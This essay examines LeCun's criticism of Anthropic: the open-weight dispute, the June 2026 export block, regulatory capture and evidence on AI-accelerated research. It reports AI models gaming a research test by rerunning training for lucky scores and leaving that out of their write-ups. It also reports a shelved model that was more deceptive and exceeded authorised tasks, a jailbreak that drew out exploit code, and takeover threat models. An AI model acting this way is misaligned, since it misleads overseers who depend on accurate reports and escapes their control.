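LeCun's most specific accusation is that Anthropic wants to make open models illegal. The question became urgent in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to matching the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

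People drew the obvious conclusion. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the missing names were "far more interesting" than the signatures, as The Next Web reported. A few days before Amodei replied, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open models. (OpenAI gave those warnings and signed the letter anyway.)

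Amodei's reply of 27 July, in which he denied ever having advocated a ban, also explains why he thinks one would not work. Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a rule for American businesses would not stop them. It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal. Anthropic published the statement with three measures that he does want:

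- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on huge numbers of answers from a stronger one.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests before release.

The first two measures would hinder Chinese AI companies, including those that release open models and compete with Anthropic, but both would apply whether or not a model is open. Amodei's stated reason is that an authoritarian government could use a secret model just as well as a published one, and perhaps more dangerously.

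LeCun's accusation has some force against the third measure. Amodei wants less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, to be exempt. Among the most capable models, though, the same test can have very different results for open and closed models, as Anthropic's own products show. Fable and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic thought Fable safe enough for anyone to use but limited Mythos 5 to selected users. If it published the weights, anyone could run the model without the classifiers, so a tester would have to judge it as Mythos 5. An open model with the same abilities would therefore probably fail a test that Fable passes.

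Amodei accepts that open models may carry more risk, but he wants tests to determine whether a particular model is too dangerous. He also mentions new training methods that may make open models safer. The published record does not support the claim that Anthropic has sought to outlaw open models, only the weaker claim that it wants a rule that could block the release of the most capable ones, at least until someone finds safeguards that users cannot remove.

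### The June 2026 block

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to both models, in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would need a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

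The government was worried about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. Many of them could find the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

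This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If Kimi K2.7 could already do the same thing, taking Fable away from the public did not protect anyone from it. The argument works well against the report from Amazon, but it does not cover jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic itself thought the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people can easily get around the safeguards, a government has some reason to step in.

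Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because by that standard no frontier company could release anything. The company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

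Anthropic had asked for the government to have such a power, but its complaint about the procedure was fair when the government used that power on the company. The government used export controls, which Congress wrote mainly with the movement of goods and technology in mind. The Harvard Law Review blog noted that it is unclear whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later confirmed to Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and said that the law did not require them to.

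Lutnick lifted the block in stages. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) put more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on the list. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable came back for users worldwide the next day.

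Anthropic had to make concessions in return. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. It promised to let the government test important new models before release, to share information about jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It also began writing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

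The way the block ended supports LeCun's case more than the order itself does. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating privately with a cabinet secretary, and ended up helping to write a standard that other companies may have to follow. A small developer that received the same letter might not have been able to do either. That is a good reason to prefer a public law with fixed rules, which Anthropic was also asking for in this case.

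### Where the limits stood in early December 2026

| Limit | Who decided | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos models only for selected organisations (April 2026) | Anthropic | Everyone outside its access programmes | Restricted access continued with Mythos 5; the public can use Fable, which has more safeguards |
| Guardrails against using Fable to develop frontier LLMs (June 2026) | Anthropic | Users of Fable | Anthropic gave up the secrecy in June |
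| Promise to pause if protections are not ready (2023) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Dropped on 24 February 2026 |
| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Runs until January 2027, possibly longer |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Anthropic | Anthropic, and customers waiting for those models | Continues until the misuse classifiers improve |
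| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve future ones | Anthropic | Anthropic's researchers | An experiment, announced on 30 November |
| SB 53 | California | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| Mandatory tests, and a government power to block release | Congress would have to decide | Developers of sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Anthropic's proposal |
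| Federal speed limit and pacing rules | Congress would have to decide | Frontier developers | Amodei's proposal |
| Licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic, and in practice all users of both models | Imposed on 12 June 2026, withdrawn on 30 June |

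## Do safety warnings serve the companies that issue them?

Safety warnings can serve the company that issues them, even when it is not lying. A restriction that Anthropic believes in may still win it customers, or cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. LeCun's question in Seoul about who benefits is therefore fair. A few of Anthropic's decisions have suited its business suspiciously well, but it has also made enough expensive decisions that the warnings are probably not just a business tactic.

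### How a warning can pay

Suppose a large AI company warns that advanced models could help terrorists. Voters worry, and politicians pass a law that requires every developer, including that company, to run safety tests and keep records. The law may still give the company an advantage over smaller competitors, because much of the work costs a small developer about as much as a large one.

Suppose complying with a safety rule costs a company $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million in revenue would spend half and might have to close. If it did, the large company would have one less competitor, whether or not it believed its own warning.

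An exemption changes the result. If the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing, and a company just above the threshold pays 2%. The thresholds are therefore the first place to look for signs of regulatory capture.

Licences can favour established companies too, because they take time to obtain. While a regulator examines a new model, an established company can keep selling its old ones, but a start-up may have nothing to sell. The established company probably also knows the officials and may have helped write the standard they apply.

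A law can also forbid the way a rival releases its models. If a law required every developer to be able to cut off a dangerous user, Anthropic could comply at once with Claude, but the developer of an open-weight model could not, because it has no control over the copies on other people's computers.

Safety warnings can benefit a company even if they don't lead to a law. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is powerful, and a reputation for care may reassure investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the leading AI companies are building "a wall or a moat" and giving safety as the reason. He told the Associated Press that they can hold back smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chipmakers (*Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled*, Hürriyet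 Daily News, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, sees a different advantage. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a longer version of the same story, she complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI that helps to kill people. A company may be more comfortable arguing about superintelligence than about last month's hacking incident.

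OpenAI's sales leadership had noticed the commercial value of Anthropic's message earlier in the year. In April, Business Today reported on a leaked memo, attributed to OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that described Anthropic's story as "built on fear, restriction" and control by a small elite. Dresser was competing with Anthropic for customers, so she was not a neutral source. Five months later, OpenAI's chief executive was giving warnings similar to Anthropic's.

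### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the early theory of regulatory capture, an industry tends to take over the officials who are supposed to control it. The economist George Stigler pointed out that many groups try to do this, and worked on predicting which would succeed. Sam Peltzman added that no group gets everything it wants, because officials have to balance several demands and so serve the public at least partly.

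Bruce Yandle, who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to know why rules that make somebody rich so often come with a noble argument. His example, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), was the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they sincerely thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they made money when their legal competitors had to close for a day.

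Yandle thought such rules last because they have both kinds of supporter, Baptists who supply the moral case and bootleggers who quietly supply political money. Sixteen years later, his *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added that bootleggers care mostly about the details of a rule. For example, they would never support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because that would hurt their own sales.

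An AI company acting as a bootlegger would want limits on other people's use of AI but not on its own. The guardrails that Anthropic planned to hide in Fable fit that description well, since they hindered outsiders who wanted to build frontier LLMs but not Anthropic's own researchers. The speed limit that Amodei wants on self-improving AI does not fit, because it would restrict what may be Anthropic's most valuable use of Claude.

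Yandle also lists the kinds of rules that suggest bootleggers are involved: uniform federal standards that keep newcomers out, rules that are stricter for new plants than for old ones, and rules that require a particular technology, especially if the bootleggers own the patent. Amodei has asked for a federal law that individual states may exceed, which a bootlegger would be unlikely to want. His preferred form of pacing also rewards results and doesn't prescribe a method. It could still favour Anthropic if Anthropic had a large say in what counts as good enough.

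When LeCun attacked pacing, he did not explain how a company could profit from a rule that slows its own next model. One of Yandle's cases suggests how. In the early 1990s, American courts and officials restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres, but the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier.

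If every frontier company slowed down, each could likewise sell its current model for longer and put off an expensive training run. But timber buyers had few alternatives, whereas a customer tired of waiting for the next Claude could switch to a Chinese open-weight model. A slowdown would pay well only if something held those models back too. Amodei's proposals on chip exports and distillation might do that, so combining them with a slowdown could be quite profitable for American companies. The combination also makes sense if he is sincere, because someone who fears authoritarian governments would not want to slow down and let them take the lead.

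### GPT-2

LeCun traces Amodei's supposed campaign against open models back to GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full model and called that decision a "publication experiment". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the staged release that followed, in which OpenAI published increasingly large versions with time in between to study the risks and benefits. OpenAI released the full model that November.

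The Cornell credibility scores are a good example of what OpenAI learned while it waited. They look more informative with a third, smaller version of the model included:

| Version of GPT-2 | Credibility score | Gain over the next smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion parameters (the full model) | 6.91 | 0.19 |

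Doubling the size the second time therefore added very little. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

Other tests gave OpenAI more reason for caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for causes such as white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But after nine months OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of anyone misusing GPT-2, though it admitted it could not know of every threat. The fear had some basis, but in hindsight OpenAI was too cautious.

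The GPT-2 episode is poor evidence of a plan to outlaw open models, because OpenAI ended it by giving away the code and the weights. OpenAI noted that other groups had published larger language models since August, so by then the delay was hardly protecting a lead. It had kept to the schedule to provide a test case for future releases. LeCun's argument is stronger for the next model, GPT-3, because OpenAI never published its weights and sold access instead. Selling access suited the company's finances, but it does not show that the worry about GPT-2 was fake.

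### A beautiful coincidence

Ben Thompson, a business analyst, has a more convincing account of Anthropic than LeCun's. His June 2026 Stratechery article, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, begins with a problem every frontier company has, which is that models are extremely expensive to build and free ones, mostly from China, soon become almost as good. To escape this, Anthropic needs to own the software people work in all day and needs data about how they use it.

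Thompson argues that Anthropic keeps finding safety reasons for doing what its business needs. When it released Fable, it began keeping all users' data for 30 days, including data it had promised business customers it would not keep. Anthropic said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on it. Thompson points out that Anthropic could have guaranteed this by storing the data with a third party, but did not. He expects it to start training on the data eventually if customers put up with the new policy.

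Thompson is also scathing about the hidden limits on LLM development, which Anthropic estimated would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. He does not blame a company for refusing to help its competitors, but he concludes that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be building frontier LLMs. In an earlier piece, which Reece (2026) quotes, he wrote that a decision to cut off would-be competitors looked to him like "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision" and to Anthropic's employees like a regrettable necessity.

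But Thompson does not accuse anybody of lying. He thinks the safety explanations work because Anthropic believes them, and he accepts that the company was right to be cautious with Mythos. The belief helps Anthropic attract researchers and excuse one profitable decision after another, which he calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and was often right. He finds the same confidence much more alarming in a company that hopes to build superintelligence.

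This is a good description of how a sincere company can end up serving itself, and the data policy supports it. But Thompson mostly discusses profitable decisions. He does mention Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, in which Anthropic risked government business by seeking tighter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons than the department wanted. Thompson reads this as Anthropic wanting the final say. If profitable and costly decisions both count as signs of ambition, his theory is hard to refute. His forecasts are easier to check. He expects Anthropic to restrict software developers' direct access to its models, citing safety, but developers could still buy access to Fable 5.2 in early December.

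### The subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei knew his slowdown plan might be illegal. In his September essay, he wrote that the US government could mediate the talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude.

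Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

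The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. They also cite the July letter signed by employees of several AI companies, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Publicly praising a rival's idea falls far short of agreeing to restrict competition. ABC News reported that OpenAI representatives later told reporters they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. That may help the plaintiffs more, although talks alone don't amount to an agreement.

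The suit supports LeCun less than one might expect. He says restrictions shut out competitors, but a pause by four leading companies would give everyone else time to catch up. The plaintiffs say the harm falls on customers. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also seems to take the danger seriously. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between self-interested companies control its safety.

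Rivals may also have good reasons to talk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that joint tests and shared information could make a catastrophe less likely, and that fear of antitrust law may discourage them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) warned that the same law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested. The request for a waiver is weak evidence of Amodei's motives, because a cartel and a group of frightened scientists would both want one. The content of the companies' discussions would be better evidence, since they can compare ways to contain an agent without sharing release dates for their next models.

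### The expensive decisions

Anthropic held Mythos back, offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and in November paused general releases of new frontier models. Customers may well have gone elsewhere in the meantime. If the warnings were only a tactic, Anthropic would presumably not have given up this much for them.

The lost revenue is hard to estimate, though, and may be smaller than it looks. Computing power is scarce, as Thompson notes, and a company that can sell nearly all its capacity with an older model loses less by withholding a new one. Part of the $100 million also went to large companies that may become paying customers.

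OpenAI has made a comparable sacrifice. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The news was embarrassing for a company courting investors. But an agent that deceives its user and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

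The rules that Anthropic has supported are harder to explain as a tactic against small companies, because both SB 53 and Amodei's proposed tests are lenient toward ordinary small developers. The company with $20 million in revenue would not have to spend $10 million under either, unless it trained one of the most capable models in the world. A well-funded start-up might train such a model before it had much revenue, so a test that applies only above a certain amount of computing power could still burden a serious new competitor.

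Like LeCun, President Trump finds the companies' behaviour suspicious, but for the opposite reason. According to Huamani, Trump asked why their leaders would want regulation that, if strong, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". LeCun thinks regulation would protect them. Either could be true, depending on the law, but the same law could not both protect a company and bankrupt it.

The warnings also come from people who don't work for any frontier company, including Hinton and Bengio. Bengio fears advanced AI but also objects to Anthropic's power over it. In April 2026, after Anthropic alone had decided who would get Mythos, he told Fortune that it made no sense to let private individuals decide what happens to other people's infrastructure. Academics have reputations to protect and may be wrong, but Anthropic's profits can't explain Bengio's fears. They also don't easily explain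 the case of Coxon, who gave up his equity to leave.

### LeCun's own interests

LeCun told Axios "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful, as Capacity reported. He has a commercial interest of his own as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to LLMs. The company can raise money and hire good researchers more easily if people believe that LLMs have no future. In a January 2026 *New York Times* interview, summarised by NYU (2026), he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end".

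So when LeCun says that today's AI is too stupid to be dangerous, he is also criticizing a competitor's product. But self-interest is a weak explanation for his opposition to a slowdown, because it is not obvious which position would pay him better. A law that held back LLMs might send money and talent to his company, AMI Labs, at least if it left world models alone. A broader law on advanced AI could later restrict AMI Labs too.

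LeCun's support for open models looks sincere. According to French Tech Journal, he argued vehemently for publishing Llama 2 while at Meta, and talk of restricting publications helped drive him out of the company. Opening Llama suited Meta at the time, but he kept the same view when openness no longer suited the company. Amodei deserves the same credit, because he worried about AI before he founded Anthropic.

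### What a motive can tell us

A company that sells burglar alarms has a good reason to exaggerate the risk of burglary, so a sensible customer would check the police figures instead of relying on its leaflets. Those figures may still be high, because the company's motive doesn't affect how many burglaries happen.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, which is odds of 1 to 9. If Anthropic is three times as likely to issue a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the warning should raise those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If Anthropic would issue the same warning in either case because doing so benefits the company, the reader's estimate should stay at 10%.

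Proving that Anthropic profits from its warnings can at most make them worthless as evidence, but LeCun's argument works only if it also makes the danger less probable. Without the warnings, the reader has to judge the danger from other evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and outside evaluators' findings. LeCun's reassurances are likewise no reason to relax if AMI Labs would profit from them whether or not they were true.

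Motives matter more for deciding whom to trust with power. If Anthropic helps write a safety standard, outsiders cannot check every choice it makes, and a company that fools itself may do as much harm as a dishonest one. Thompson's worry about sincere people with enormous power is therefore a good reason to have a public body write the standard, even if Amodei is right about everything.

### Telling sincerity from strategy

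The best evidence that a company believes its own warnings is conduct that would be foolish if it didn't, such as accepting a disadvantage that its rivals don't share. Anthropic did badly by this standard in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, and better in November, when it alone delayed training its next model. But a company that didn't believe its warnings might still accept a six-week delay to improve its reputation just before a sale of shares. If Anthropic extends the delay in January while OpenAI and Google continue training, that will be much stronger evidence.

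How a company acts when a danger turns out to be smaller than it feared is also evidence of its motives. OpenAI published GPT-2 once the tests looked reassuring, and Anthropic released Fable once it had safeguards it trusted. A company that wanted a permanent excuse to withhold its models would have found new reasons to wait.

Anthropic could easily dispel some of the suspicion. It could store the retained user data with a third party, as Thompson suggests, or let an outsider publish what the companies say to one another about pacing. It could also publish its best safety methods so that rivals, including developers of open models, could use them for free. If Anthropic believes that a competitor's unsafe model might kill everyone, it has a strong reason to help make that model safer, even if it then loses some customers to it.

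If AMI Labs builds a powerful system, LeCun could show that he means his comparison with jets by having outsiders approve it before release, even if no law requires that.

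## Is there a case for slowing development?

There is a reasonable case for slowing work that uses AI systems to help build their successors. The case for slowing AI in general is weaker, and a short delay at one company achieves very little. LeCun rejects both cases because he thinks that, outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, and that it improves too gradually for a sudden takeover. The evidence from 2026 supports part of each claim, but not enough to show that a slowdown would be pointless.

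### LeCun's view of LLMs

According to Nam, LeCun said in Seoul that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but most information about the real world is far less predictable. He uses this to explain why a technology that writes good software has not produced a robot with a 10-year-old's abilities or a car that can drive itself anywhere. It is also why he doubts that an LLM can reliably predict the consequences of its actions.

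At VivaTech in June, LeCun compared LLMs to the printing press, which spreads knowledge but doesn't create it. French Tech Journal reported that he accepts they are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some programming, but sees no path from them to human-level intelligence. He also said there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", a jab at Amodei's best-known phrase.

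### Mathematics and software

LeCun's exception for mathematics now covers a great deal. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

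The comparison with the printing press therefore fails in mathematics, because a press can only print proofs that someone has already written. LeCun's explanation for the exception also looks doubtful, since a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years was hardly a predictable sequence. A better explanation may be that a computer can check a proof or test a program immediately, so a developer can train a model on a huge number of attempts without paying people to judge them. If so, AI may also become inventive in other fields where developers find a way to check answers automatically.

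Checking whether a new way of training AI works well is much slower, and the evidence there fits LeCun's premise better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a technique for improving a model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours on AI training chips, no internet access, and a good existing method to beat. Epoch then compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

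Fable 5 achieved no improvement, and Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper and still did not match its result. The test covered only one invention, and matching a published success is a high bar because most human researchers' ideas fail too. But the test is good evidence that AI could not yet do a whole research project of this kind alone.

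The test was less reassuring about safety. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats at all. A company that uses such a model for research, including safety research, has to check everything the model reports.

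### Seeing and predicting

There is decent evidence for LeCun's view that LLMs have a poor grasp of the physical world. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

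The test exaggerates how often AI fails at easy things, because the Google team built it from questions that at least one of five older models had got wrong. But other tests found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models by cause, and attributed 53% to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 16% of 2,876 items in all three runs, including 62% of the counting items.

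The evidence on prediction is less favorable to LeCun. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can work out how a movement changes a scene. On questions that compare objects, such as which is closer, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people 87.2%. On questions that require judging distance, the model scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. People often answered as if nothing had moved. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different subsets of the questions, and choosing an answer about a picture is far easier than steering a car through traffic. Still, a system that could not predict the effects of a movement at all would not get these scores.

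### Does danger require understanding?

A program can be too unreliable to drive a car and still be good at breaking into computers, because a driver has to succeed every time and an attacker usually needs only one success. A car that handles 99% of junctions correctly has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake on a trip with 50 junctions. An agent that breaks into a company's network on only 5% of its attempts has a 99% chance of getting in at least once in 100 independent attempts, though in practice defenders may notice the early attempts and block later ones.

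Some dangers do not require new knowledge. The WannaCry worm had no intelligence, yet in 2017 it spread between computers and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A model that correctly repeated existing instructions for making a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it invented nothing. LeCun answers that developers can train models not to give such instructions. That may be true, but the safety would then come from the training, not from the model's lack of originality.

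A takeover would be much harder than an attack. To stay in control while people fought back, an AI system would have to handle surprises, keep its electricity supply, and either run machines or persuade people to run them. LeCun's doubts about a takeover deserve to be taken seriously. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could seize the internet, which would be harder than an attack but easier than a takeover. Breaking into many computers is mostly a matter of software, but their owners can unplug them.

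In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on how soon more dangerous models will arrive.

### Is progress still gradual?

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic supplied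 free use of its models for the work.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method:

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's internal index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

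At 1.1 times, there would be hardly any acceleration to worry about. METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up is also uncertain, although the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative so as not to risk helping other developers go faster. The unreleased models make the acceleration visible, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate of progress.

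METR's and Epoch's findings can both be true. Epoch asked whether AI could complete a project alone, while METR studied a company where people choose the questions and AI does much of the work. A scientist with a very fast assistant can get twice as much done even if the assistant never has an original idea.

The assistant may have to be very fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, or two in total. If the total doubles to four and computing power still contributes one, better methods must now contribute three, triple what they did before.

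Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, tripling output takes nine times the labour, because output grows only with the square root of labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises this to perhaps ten because the easiest discoveries run out first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The calculation depends on several assumptions, so ten is a rough guess, but even half that would be a big change in how research works.

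Cotra warns that if the acceleration keeps feeding on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, however, considers runaway progress "far from inevitable". He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but thinks that what happens afterwards is a separate question. Even if AI could do unlimited research work, it might still have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. He argues that the doubling so far rules out the view that this limit would prevent any large speed-up, but that the limit could still become a problem later.

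LeCun is right that nothing in this evidence looks like an all-powerful AI appearing overnight. The remaining question is whether testing can keep up with development.

### The case for buying time

Outside evaluators might need three months to test a new model properly, and the developer might then need three months to fix the problems they find. If a new model arrives every six months, they have just enough time to finish. If one arrives every three months, the developer is training the next model before it has fixed the last one. Hiring more evaluators may help, but some problems appear only after a system has been in use for a while.

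This is the main argument for pacing, and people outside Anthropic make it too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Technical primer* that automated research could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and to develop protections. It adds that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI shapes the next more, with fewer people involved who might notice a mistake, and that more evaluators would not solve this problem. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gave much the same reason for wanting the option to slow down. AISI also says that progress could slow for other reasons.

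In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had reached one of the warning levels in its safety policy, the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra notes that Anthropic had warned at the start of the month, in the filing for its sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

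METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and thought the August risk report understated the acceleration. That doesn't fit LeCun's picture of a company that exaggerates danger for profit, since Anthropic played down what may be its most alarming number. But this could also have been selfish, because a company may be slow to admit crossing a threshold that brings it extra duties.

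### What a slowdown would cost

Jensen Huang advised against slowing down at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September. "Run as fast as you can," he said, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Amodei had spoken there the same day in favour of slowing down. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers use, so his advice also serves its business, but delay does have real drawbacks.

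Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and that he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a short delay in development would lead to more deaths.

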